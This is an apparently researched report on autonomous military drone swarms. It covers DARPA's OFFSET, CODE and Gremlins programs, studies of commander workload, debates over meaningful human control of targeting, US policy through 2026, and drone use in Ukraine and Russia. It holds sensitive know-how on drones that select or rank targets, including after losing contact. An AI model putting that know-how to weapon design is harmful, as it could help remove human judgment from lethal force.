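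Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes autonomous weapons, objected for a different reason. He told Knight that it was against American interests to have such weapons "cheap enough that every terrorist can afford them". He wanted governments to stigmatize and ban autonomous weapons, as they had done with biological weapons. That year, a commission advising Congress on AI had recommended that the United States resist a ban. Tegmark called the recommendation a strategic mistake.

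His argument does not depend on how many decisions a supervisor can make, since a terrorist group could do without a supervisor. OFFSET supports his point about cost. The Raytheon team's commercial robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so 100 of the most expensive model would have cost less than $400,000. But the teams needed four years and a lot of specialized software to make their robots work together. Terrorists would find the program hard to repeat, although they might be able to copy the software if it leaked.

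### Measuring the commander's workload

The Raytheon team measured how hard its commanders were working during the Fort Campbell experiment. Julie Adams, an Oregon State University roboticist who helped lead the project, wrote a paper about it with two employees of SIFT, another company on the team. They answered "Yes!" to the question in the paper's title.

The commander worked in a room without a view of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that the commander could start in stages. The commander could also give new orders, such as surveying a particular building. Software normally chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a prepared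 play and adjusts it.

Two commanders took turns. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded how much they spoke and heard. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined estimates of their mental, physical, visual, listening and speaking effort into a score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

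The team collected 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts. The average was about 47, and 377 scores, or 3.1 percent, indicated overload. Each score covered five seconds, so overload totaled about 31 minutes in 17 hours. It occurred in eight shifts, and the longest episode lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

The longest episode happened on a day with strong winds and repeated network failures. The team had just restarted the system with only 30 robots, all simulated, and the commander was struggling to get orders through. Dealing with faults therefore put more strain on the commander than commanding a large swarm did.

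The previous day, the team had performed for distinguished visitors and tried to launch all 91 of its real robots at once. Many blocked one another's paths. The commander would normally have let the robots sort this out on their own, but with visitors watching, quickly began issuing new orders. About 16 percent of the scores indicated overload during the visit, compared with under 5 percent afterward.

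One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose the robots for a task. The launch area held real drones, while simulated ones appeared only on the display. The commander had to select the simulated ones by hand, and a mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

The same commander described another occasion when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old, saying, "We were flying blind." Such delays would be especially dangerous when a commander is approving an attack. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 42 meters in 30 seconds, far enough to enter or leave a building that a robot is about to attack.

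#### How far the measurements can be trusted

Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017, and each used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The study therefore shows what experts can do, but it does not establish how a soldier with a few weeks of training would cope, particularly under fire.

The measurements also have gaps. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the researchers took the value for visual effort from an existing model of a person supervising one drone. The real value could have been considerably higher, because watching the display was a large part of the commanders' job. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers filled in missing readings with random values near the average.

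Another error probably had the opposite effect. Stress raises the heart rate, and the algorithm seems to have classified some of that stress as physical effort. The 3.1 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate. The commanders' own workload ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's, which makes prolonged overload less likely, though people can misjudge how well they are coping.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the day visitors came, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 over the whole shift, after the team added 30 simulated robots. A simulated robot is easier to manage than a real one because it never blocks another robot's path or crashes. Adams said in the interview that the results were a first step and not "a final solution".

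### Managing robots and judging targets

Northrop Grumman's team reported a higher number, with a single operator directing 174 robots at once by the end of the Fort Campbell experiment. The operator drew commands on a map with a mouse, for example circling an area for drones to scan. The team did not measure the operator's workload, but in its paper it called for a proper study once more of the planned tactics were ready.

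The operator also had a lot of help. A separate commander followed the mission and decided what the swarm should do next, while an engineer looked after the robots' condition. A field officer and eight or nine support staff handled the machines and safety. Counting everyone, the team had about 14 robots per person. Raytheon's commander had help too, including people who changed batteries and a colleague who could specify which building to survey.

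Many of these jobs would exist in any test, and better robots could eliminate some of them. Raytheon's drones, for example, could request a replacement when their batteries ran low, without involving the commander. But a claim that one person controlled a swarm meant only that one person entered its orders.

Northrop Grumman's robots mostly scouted. Errors in sensors and position estimates kept the ground robots from entering buildings and often foiled attempts to attack enemies. The 174 robots are therefore impressive evidence that one operator can run a large search, but weak evidence about whether one operator can supervise an assault.

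A commander's workload can be low because the system is well designed or because it leaves the person out of important decisions. Having a drone change its own battery saves the commander time and gives up little that matters. Letting software decide who is an enemy also saves time, but it removes the judgment that campaigners for meaningful human control want a person to make.

Adams said in the interview that starting a prepared mission plan barely changed the workload of Raytheon's commander, who only had to press a button. Preparing a new order took more effort. One commander also noted that there was no real way to change a plan when new threats appeared, which meant issuing separate orders. Approving the whole mission would likewise be the easiest way to control an armed swarm, but it would give the person the least chance to reconsider a particular target.

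Judging real targets would require more information than the commanders had. Adams and colleagues expect that adding even a few live video feeds would increase the workload. If the recognition software made mistakes, or reported how confident it was, the commander would also have to decide when to rely on its output. The researchers do not predict how much harder this would make the job, because that would depend on the software and the display.

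Video might not have been available anyway. The Raytheon team tried live feeds in earlier OFFSET experiments and found them of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots kept losing contact. Indoors, the team's robots had no contact with the commander. CODE's approval screens were designed for aircraft that could send back at least a still picture. An OFFSET robot that found an armed person inside a building would have had to leave to ask for approval, wait for contact to return, or decide by itself whether to attack.

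When the link works, the simplest solution is to give the two jobs to different people. Northrop Grumman's team had already separated the commander from the operator, and a military service could add someone who only reviewed targets. At one possible target every 20 seconds, a reviewer who needed 10 seconds for each would be busy half the time. Two reviewers could spend twice as long on each target. Human approval of each target could therefore be practical in many missions if the service gave up the goal of having one person do everything.

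### Different ways to control a swarm

The difficulty of supervising a swarm also depends on how its members coordinate. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes four arrangements:

- **Centralized control:** one leader or computer assigns tasks to every robot.
- **Hierarchical coordination:** tasks pass down through several levels, as orders do in an army.
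- **Coordination by consensus:** the robots divide the tasks among themselves, for example by voting or bidding.
- **Emergent coordination:** each robot reacts to its neighbors, and a pattern forms, as in a flock of birds.

A centralized swarm is easier to plan for, but it may fail if an enemy destroys or jams the leader. In a swarm that coordinates by consensus or emergence, the rest can carry on if one robot is destroyed or jammed. But each robot acts on local information, which makes the swarm harder for a person to predict and control.

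OFFSET's systems were closer to the centralized end. In Raytheon's system, a central program turned the commander's orders into instructions for individual robots. Northrop Grumman's system also used a central program, although its robots bid for tasks. Northrop Grumman's team considered the central program a weakness because the operator could not command the swarm if it failed. The team planned to run the program on the robots instead. In an earlier experiment, the team had tested bidding software that let robots without direct contact with the command system take on tasks through other robots.

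Verbruggen also lists the ways an operator can influence a swarm. The operator can switch between programmed behaviors, change settings such as the distance between robots, steer one robot that the others follow, or place virtual markers that attract robots to an area or keep them away. She expects armed forces to mostly use "playbooks" of programmed behaviors, as OFFSET did.

Playbooks make a swarm easier to direct, but Verbruggen argues that they reflect the designers' intentions more than the operator's. Suppose a play called "secure the building" lets robots attack anyone with a weapon. An operator who wants to spare the local police needs a way to change that rule, or at least to know about it. Choosing the play gives the operator little control if they do not understand what it allows.

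#### Does a bigger swarm mean more work?

Verbruggen writes that operating a swarm becomes more complex with each added robot, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the person directs the group instead of controlling each robot. OFFSET's results fit both views, because giving orders and keeping track of the robots are separate tasks.

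An order to survey a building takes the same effort whether the software sends five drones or 20. Keeping track of the drones afterward is harder. The highest workload score on the day of the visitors came when the commander was trying to learn which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. A supervisor who loses track of the swarm can still give orders, but has little idea what effect those orders will have.

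Too little work can also be a problem. Verbruggen warns that people supervising highly automated systems may become bored and stop paying attention. In an emergency, they then need time to understand what has happened before they can act. None of the scores at Fort Campbell indicated too light a workload, but the commanders there had faults to fix and new orders to prepare. A more reliable swarm might leave its supervisor with nothing to do for long periods.

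#### When intervening makes things worse

Research on swarms gives some support to Chung's view that a human can hinder a swarm. A swarm needs time to rearrange itself after an order, and another order during that time can disrupt the rearrangement. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken apart, where an operator who repeatedly orders the robots to regroup may scatter them further. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence", and Verbruggen notes that operators find it highly counterintuitive.

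This is a good reason to let the robots manage their own movements, but not to let them choose their own targets. A swarm could arrange itself without interference and still wait for human approval before firing. Chung's point about speed is a stronger objection to human approval, but it mainly applies when the swarm is under attack.

More seriously, Verbruggen also reports that some researchers think it might be difficult to stop a swarm with emergent coordination once it begins acting dangerously. Engineers can check that each robot follows its rules, but this does not prove that the whole group will behave as expected. OFFSET's commanders were in a better position because Raytheon's system let them stop the robots or send them back to the launch area, as long as the robots were in contact. A commander's veto is much less useful if the robots spend part of the mission inside buildings where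 no signal reaches them.

### What swarms mean for human control

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took up human control of swarms in 2020 because diplomats were discussing human control without paying much attention to swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, urged governments to consider how people would command swarms in practice. The institute's short version, UNIDIR (2020), addresses what kind of instructions a person could give a swarm. This question is more useful than asking only whether a human is in the loop, because "search these buildings" and "attack anyone armed in these buildings" are both human instructions but leave very different decisions to the robots.

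UNIDIR expected swarms to complicate the already disputed idea of meaningful human control. If the term requires a person to examine every target, approving targets in groups would not qualify, even against a swarm of enemy drones. If a person only has to choose the mission, the 2020 exercise near Seattle might have qualified, even though its robots chose whom to attack. A workable standard would probably have to depend on the situation, allowing a swarm more freedom against incoming machines than against people in a town.

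Some later scholarship suggests that swarms may need a different idea of command. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* describes an emerging approach to governing swarms at the "edge of chaos", a term from the study of complex systems for the zone between rigid order and disorder. A swarm in that zone can adapt quickly because nobody dictates its every move. The article concludes that lawyers and policymakers need to rethink how the law applies to swarms. OFFSET's robots relied on central programs and prepared tactics, so they were still some distance from this kind of command.

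Verbruggen insists that people must remain fully accountable for what a swarm does, but she doubts it is fair to put the whole burden on an operator who struggles to control it. The OFFSET commander working with positions half a minute old faced a mild version of this problem. If the robots had been armed and one had killed a civilian, an inquiry would have had to ask whether the commander could have known where the robot was, and also who had decided to deploy a swarm that its commander could not follow.

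## Why was Gremlins cited in a debate about weapons?

In 2017 the security analyst Irving Lachow cited Gremlins as an example of a swarm that a debate about lethal weapons could overlook. The program is relevant mainly because unarmed drones can find targets for other weapons to attack. None of the tests DARPA reported between 2019 and 2021 involved weapons or selecting targets, and few other people cited the program in the debate over autonomous weapons.

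### What the drones were supposed to carry

DARPA wanted to show that an aircraft could launch several drones, recover them in flight and use them again. In DARPA's *Friendly “Gremlins” Could Enable Cheaper, More Effective, Distributed Air Operations* (2015), program manager Dan Patt said the drones could carry reconnaissance equipment and "other modular, non-kinetic payloads", a description that covers jammers but not bombs. The technical topics DARPA listed for bidders were launch and recovery, cheap airframes and precise flight control. The list did not include recognizing or choosing targets.

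Patt expected each drone to last about 20 flights, so the military would not throw away an engine and sensors on every mission, as it does with a missile. If a drone costs $1 million, 20 flights bring that to $50,000 a flight, before fuel and repairs. If an enemy shoots down one drone in ten on each mission, the average drone makes only (1 − 0.9²⁰) ÷ 0.1, or about 8.8 flights, and the cost rises to about $114,000 a flight. Even then, reuse would let an air force fly many more missions for the same money.

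The resulting drone, the X-61A, was about 14 feet long and weighed some 1,600 pounds with fuel, roughly the size of a cruise missile. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed both Gremlins and CODE, described two missions in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019). In a major war, many drones could overwhelm air defenses, and losing some would be acceptable. In a secret operation against a weaker enemy, a C-130 could release two to four drones to place sensors or make its own route safer.

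Wierzbanowski was doubtful about arming the Gremlins drones. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the drone was "made for sensors and nonkinetic capabilities". AFCEA's *Gremlins to Use Collaborative Autonomy Technology* reports that it could carry about 150 pounds of sensors in its nose. Engineers would have to redesign it to put weapons in the middle and keep it balanced. He thought the services would do better to launch a missile they already had. His objection was about efficiency, so it doesn't rule out an armed version. A Hellfire missile, which American drones commonly carry, weighs about 100 pounds, less than the sensor payload.

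Tim Keeter, who ran the program at the contractor Dynetics, told Air & Space Forces Magazine before the first flight that Gremlins would be most useful for helping to "deliver lethality" in heavily defended areas. He also suggested that the drones might someday carry out missions without human control, even when they could not communicate with their users. Keeter hoped to sell the drones, and the tests in his company's contract did not cover either ability.

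### Catching a drone in flight

The C-130 and the drone flew at about 170 miles per hour, and the larger plane left turbulent air behind it. Flying the drone straight into the cargo bay would have endangered the crew, so Dynetics caught it on a cable first. Accounts by Dynetics' *Gremlins Air Vehicles* (2022) and the journalist Keith Button describe the steps:

1. An operator orders the drone to meet the C-130. The drone flies to an assigned position behind the plane and stays there.
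2. The C-130 tows a 200-pound, bullet-shaped device below the worst of the turbulence. When engineers are satisfied that everything is working, the drone moves closer to it.
3. An operator orders the capture. The drone raises a short arm from the top of its body and flies the arm into the bullet.
4. Clamps inside the bullet grip the arm. The drone's engine shuts down and its wing folds.
5. Operators aboard the C-130 start a winch that slowly reels in the cable.
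6. A mechanical arm hanging from the open rear door takes hold of the drone and pulls it inside.

A remote pilot could not have docked the drone by hand, because the radio delay was too long and the drone had to be accurate to within a few centimeters. The approaching drone also disturbed the air around the bullet, which made the bullet bob. In the early attempts, the software steered toward where the bullet had just been. If the bullet was rising at 20 centimeters per second and the software was a quarter of a second behind, the drone would have arrived 5 centimeters too low. Engineers eventually rewrote the software to predict the bullet's motion.

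Gremlins depended on autonomy for flying. Managers at a two-seat station aboard the C-130 gave the drone permission to move to each new stage, while the software made adjustments too fast and fine for a person. A military service could divide control of an attack in the same way, but a drone flying behind a C-130 can wait for permission much more easily than one whose radio link is jammed.

### What the tests showed

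Dynetics originally had until late 2019 to recover four drones within 30 minutes. An earthquake damaged the planned test site at China Lake, California, and the flights moved to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The results below come from DARPA's *Gremlins Program Completes First Flight Test for X-61A Vehicle* (2020), Shephard Media's *Dynetics claims ‘major step forward’ with latest Gremlins test* (2020), DARPA (2020) and Defense News' *DARPA has caught a Gremlin drone in midair*.

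| Date | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | First launch and free flight | The drone flew for more than an hour and a half, but its main parachute failed and the team lost it |
| July 2020 | Checks of the whole system before a recovery attempt | Dynetics reported progress toward a recovery |
| Autumn 2020 | Nine attempts to dock three drones | All nine missed by inches, and the drones landed by parachute |
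| October 2021 | Four flights to attempt recovery | The team lost one drone to a power fault, landed one by parachute and caught one on October 29; the recovered drone flew again and landed by parachute |

The fourth series showed that the method could work, but not that it worked reliably. Four recoveries in 30 minutes would allow an average of seven and a half minutes each, and the team had managed one in two years of flights. Dynetics had lost two of its five drones. DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021) reports that crews prepared the recovered drone for another flight within "24 working-hours". That could mean three eight-hour days, whereas DARPA had originally promised a turnaround of 24 hours.

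None of the goals for the first Gremlins flight concerned a weapon or a target. The goals included launching the drone, starting its engine, passing control between the air and the ground, and extending the docking arm, according to a Dynetics statement in The War Zone's *Watch DARPA’s Air-Launched And Air-Recovered “Gremlins” Drone Take Its First Flight*. Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported beforehand that the tests would not include specialized payloads, and in November 2021 Keeter still described adding payloads as work for the next phase.

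The program also produced little evidence about swarms. In March 2019, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the drones would fly preprogrammed missions without artificial intelligence or swarm behavior, "at least not yet". After the 2021 recovery, Keeter told Defense News that one operator could control up to four drones. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test* reports that each October flight involved a single X-61A, so the flights did not test whether one person could control four.

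### The plan to add CODE's software

The part of Gremlins most relevant to the dispute over target selection was a phase that DARPA had planned but not begun by late 2021. In 2019, Wierzbanowski said that if he were "king for a day" he would combine Gremlins with CODE, although no military service had offered money for it. A year later, DARPA and the Air Force agreed to add a phase of about 27 months, with the Air Force paying part of the cost. One operator aboard the host aircraft would launch, direct and recover several drones running CODE's software.

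Wierzbanowski told AFCEA that CODE was still "somewhat brittle", and that testers knew of situations where it would freeze or do something they did not want. He hoped to learn how the drones could regain contact or change plans after losing communications, and how the software would handle threats that appeared during the mission.

Critics can make a better argument from this plan than from any Gremlins flight. CODE had already made simulated attacks on newly discovered targets in scenarios without communications, and a recoverable drone could carry that software far into enemy territory. But DARPA intended to test the combination with reconnaissance sensors. It would become an autonomous weapon only if a military service armed the X-61A or connected it to something armed, and then let the system attack without a person selecting the target.

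### Who cited the program

Lachow argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a United Nations debate limited to lethal weapons could leave out swarms built for surveillance. The Geneva talks concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and a drone that carries only a camera is neither lethal nor a weapon. Governments could agree on strict rules for machines that kill without covering a swarm like Gremlins. Lachow's argument differs from Russell's claim that DARPA's programs foreshadowed planned autonomous weapons because it holds even if nobody ever arms the drones.

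In 2017, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Drone Wars Are Coming* described Gremlins as drones that would respond to certain threats independently while people monitored them. Its example was evading surface-to-air missiles, which requires no decision to attack anyone. The article also credited the drones with abilities that the X-61A did not have in its tests.

Reporters were quicker than campaigners to imagine Gremlins as weapons. Defense One's *DARPA's Gremlins could cut the costs of attack drones* (2015) predicted that the drones would attack targets or gather intelligence, although Patt had mentioned only non-kinetic payloads. In 2018, Button's *Dynetics team selected by DARPA to develop and flight test air-launched drones* also listed striking targets among the possible uses. A caption in *The Looming Swarm* described the drones as attacking targets. These reporters described what a military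 might do with the aircraft but did not address whether a person would approve the attacks.

Campaigners had more dramatic examples than Gremlins. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield*, which quoted Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, discussed armed swarms without mentioning the program. It described a test in which fighter jets released 103 tiny Perdix drones, and Navy boats that could distinguish friendly vessels from hostile ones. Gremlins had not yet flown at the time, and when it did, its main achievement was catching a drone on a cable, which had little to do with the Campaign's concerns about human control over force.

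### Do unarmed swarms belong in the debate?

Lachow's concern is strongest when surveillance drones work with armed aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction* describes a swarm in which "sensor drones" find possible targets and "attack drones" strike them. In the valley from the earlier examples, an unarmed Gremlin might spot the second missile launcher and send its position to a distant bomber. A person has selected the target if an officer studies the picture and orders an attack, but nobody has if software sends the coordinates straight to a missile. A diplomat who examined the drone and the missile separately could miss that they form an autonomous weapon together, because the drone is unarmed and the missile only flies where the software directs it.

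A person who makes the final choice may still depend heavily on the drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that diplomats focus too narrowly on the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Armies spread targeting decisions among many people. An analyst who proposes one target and disregards others has already limited what the commander can choose. Software aboard a surveillance swarm could limit the commander's options in the same way by selecting which vehicles to photograph and which pictures to send. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect intelligence gathering to be among the first uses of robot swarms, so this problem could arise well before anyone fields an armed swarm.

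The Pentagon's rules have part of the gap Lachow identified. Directive 3000.09 covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so an autonomous drone that jams radars could count as a weapon, although the 2012 version exempted some electronic attacks on equipment from senior review. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a Gremlin carrying only a camera, no matter how much autonomy the drone had in choosing where to look.

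Low cost and changeable payloads are weaker reasons for treating Gremlins as a warning. Reuse makes large groups of drones more affordable, and Keeter spoke of sending "multiple volleys" to overwhelm an enemy. But a drone that explodes on its target can't be reused, so midair recovery is no help to the small, single-use weapons that Russell and Article 36 fear. It would help a drone that drops a bomb and returns, the version Wierzbanowski considered inefficient.

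How drones are launched and recovered also doesn't show who selects their targets. DARPA called its idea "aircraft carriers in the sky". A carrier lets aircraft reach distant targets, but its catapults do not determine whether a pilot or a computer decides what to attack. Dynetics' cable and winch would work equally well whether the drones needed a person's approval for every strike or for none.

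Another objection to widening the debate is practical. If helping to find a target made a machine an autonomous weapon, the term would cover satellites, radars and most military cameras, and governments would never agree to restrict them all. Negotiators could instead ask whether a person judges the target between the sensor's report and the attack. That standard would raise concern about a network that passed its findings directly to missiles, but not about Gremlins as DARPA tested it.

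That rule would not address dangers that come from surveillance alone. Klare, for example, worries about swarms that can find nuclear missile launchers. Limits on searching for those launchers would fit better in a nuclear arms agreement than in the Geneva talks.

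## Have later events supported either reading?

By December 2026, the public evidence modestly favored the officials' prediction for American weapons. No public evidence showed that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but the Pentagon had not denied having one, and its promises of human control were loose enough to allow it. The critics' prediction fits foreign weapons better, because Russia has deployed a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets by itself. Such weapons make the trend more credible, though they also make it less likely that DARPA caused it.

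### What each reading predicts

If the critics were right, armed forces would by now have switched from approving each target to approving areas or types of target for offensive weapons in the field. If the officials were right, people would still select the targets, and a drone that lost contact would not start attacks on new ones.

The critics expected drones that would attack the second launcher in the valley after the radio failed. But General Selva's assurances were the strictest that officials gave, and they imply drones that would leave it alone.

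Other evidence fits both predictions, such as a drone that loses contact but finishes an attack a person had approved. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself also fits both, since officials made an exception for such defenses.

Weapons sent against groups of targets are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aircraft spotted it. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm was a semi-autonomous weapon at launch because a person had selected a specific group, but it would now have to search for individual tanks and decide which ones had belonged to the formation.

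A tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour could have driven 10 kilometers in any direction in those 20 minutes. A circle of that radius covers about 314 square kilometers, so the order to attack one formation has nearly become an order to attack any tank in a large area. Directive 3000.09 does not make clear whether the swarm may continue. A military service could therefore move closer to what critics predicted without changing any rule.

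### Recent American policy

In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official attributed this to Directive 3000.09, which contains no such requirement. The assurance also depends on which decisions count as critical. If the critical decision is sending the drones into the valley, the drones could still choose for themselves which launcher to attack.

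President Trump's memorandum of the same month, which ordered a revision of the directive, also leaves room for autonomous targeting. It required military AI to be "controllable" and defined this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose supervisor never approves a target but can call off an attack would meet that definition.

The memorandum also required agencies to ensure that no company could stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. In February, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The government evidently wants to decide such questions without a supplier's veto, but that does not show how it will decide them.

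Some members of Congress feared that a hurried revision would weaken the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops and foreign civilians. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on the "fielding of autonomous weapons in or transiting their territory". He was asking for information and offered no evidence that such weapons were already abroad, though his wording might suggest it.

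The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own draft rules on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require weapons to allow human supervision, have a means of being stopped, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Association does not list a person's approval of each target among the requirements, and the draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee was prepared to accept autonomous weapons under supervision, which is closer to what the critics predicted than to what Selva promised. The required records would at least help investigators establish who or what had selected a target.

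Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could still make a difference by writing into law that humans make the decision to use force. Congress has already taken a smaller step. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an enacted law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive, and to give its reasons. This makes waivers harder to hide from Congress, though the public may never see the notices.

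Written rules protect human control only if the Pentagon follows them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always follow its AI guidelines closely. This weakens the argument that internal rules make a treaty unnecessary. It does not show that any weapon attacked without approval, because the guidelines cover much more than target selection.

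The Pentagon is organizing to use many more drones. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of cost, scale and "persistent combat power" and does not address who would select targets.

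In July, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not. The lack of reports is stronger evidence if a leak would have been likely. If someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that such a weapon is in use, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that journalists would have found out if it were, the lack of reports should lower their estimate to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent. The Pentagon could reduce the doubt by disclosing which weapons have gone through senior review, but it refused to give DefenseScoop that information in 2023.

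### What American drone projects ask of the operator

In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wanted any service member to be able to direct a formation of drones, ground robots and boats in plain English. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) described the prize challenge as a shift from buying drones in bulk to solving the larger problem of commanding them in groups.

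Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose office ran the contest with DIU, called the human "the ethical decision maker". He wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. An example would be "Destroy the air defenses in the valley by noon, and stay away from the village." That order does not specify a launcher, so whether the commander or the drones selected the target would depend on whether the drones had to wait for approval.

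NextGen Defense reports that the drones must operate within clearly defined constraints set by the operator. These could include asking before firing, which would keep target selection with a person, or only staying within a given area, which would not. DroneDJ (2026) offers better evidence for the officials' reading. It reports that several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg they thought it critical that humans stay firmly in the loop and that generative AI only translate commands. However, these were anonymous opinions about a prototype, and they do not bind the service that eventually uses it.

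The orchestrator has much in common with OFFSET, which also tried to let one person direct a large, mixed group of robots, but a shared aim does not show that one project grew out of the other. Reused software or a contract naming OFFSET would be much better evidence. CODE's later history is easier to trace, through the Navy and General Atomics, but it shows only that the software remained in use after the program ended, not that it was fielded in a weapon.

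Another Pentagon contest comes closer to testing what happens when a drone loses radio contact. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes the second phase of Drone Dominance, a program for testing cheap attack drones. Entrants would need either radios that could withstand jamming or enough onboard intelligence to "ride through comms loss and still hit a target". A drone that hits a target its pilot marked before losing contact would fit the officials' prediction, while one that finds its own target afterward would fit the critics'. The same phase would assess how easily one operator could manage several drones, which was also one of CODE's aims.

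Some existing drones can operate with a person either in the loop or on the loop. Just Security describes the Altius 600 and 700, from the American company Anduril, as able to recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has advertised them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack. That would put the operator in the loop, though the evidence for it is the company's own statement.

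If forces use the Altius that way, its operators are keeping a decision that the machine could technically make. CODE's "pre-set mission rules" left users the same choice. Practice therefore supports the officials, though the critics were right that engineers would build machines able to make that decision. An American service that bought the Altius with an autonomous mode would generally still need the senior review, even if it promised that a person would approve every attack.

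#### Software that proposes targets

A person's role can also shrink before any drone takes off. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. That rate, one attack every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that approval had become a formality, because many officers can work at once. If 100 of them had shared the work equally, each would have had almost two and a half hours per attack.

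Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school. Data that was reportedly outdated had listed the school as a military facility. A commander who approves such a target has selected it, so the officials' prediction holds, but approval is a poor safeguard if the information behind it is wrong. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. Governments would then have to examine how a target reached the commander's screen, as well as what the drone did afterward.

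### Drones in Ukraine, Russia and Libya

Recent wars offer evidence from combat. The details about Swarmer, a US-based startup whose software Ukrainian forces use, come from *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting. Just Security describes the other cases. Neither source connects any of these weapons with CODE, OFFSET or Gremlins.

| Case | Who selected the target | Quality of the evidence |
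|---|---|---|
| Drone groups running Swarmer's software, Ukraine | The operator, who orders each strike | Fairly detailed, but secondhand |
| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Operators chose groups of targets; drones could rank the targets within them | Brief description of a known attack |
| Russia's V2U drone, from February 2025 | Reportedly the drone | Ukrainian intelligence on what the drone can do |
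| Turkey's Kargu-2 drone, Libya | Disputed | A 2021 UN report, which the manufacturer contests |

A typical Swarmer mission uses only three drones. One watches the ground, and the other two can carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets the zone where the drones search for Russian positions, then orders strikes on targets marked in the first drone's video. The drones decide which bomber goes first and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining bombs. They keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed.

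A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." The article's subtitle says the drones "strike on initiative", but the article itself describes a human in the loop. If a person examines and chooses each target, the work is divided as Pentagon officials promised.

The operator's control has limits, though. It is unclear from the article whether a person or software marks the targets in the video. To avoid jamming, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, so an order to stop may be delayed. A person on foot can cover 84 meters in that minute. A single order to attack could release up to 50 bombs.

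Each group also has a crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator), or one person per drone, while CODE's goal was one person for six. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, has tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with 100. If three people handled 100 drones, each would have about 33, and the risk of hurried approvals would be much more serious. For now, the small groups fit the judgment in TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* that military swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

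In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final groups of targets. If a drone then lost contact, its software could steer it, identify and rank targets, and detonate it on impact. This goes further than Swarmer's reported practice because the software could choose targets within a group that a person had approved. The Pentagon would still call the drone semi-autonomous if the group was specific enough, such as the bombers parked on one runway.

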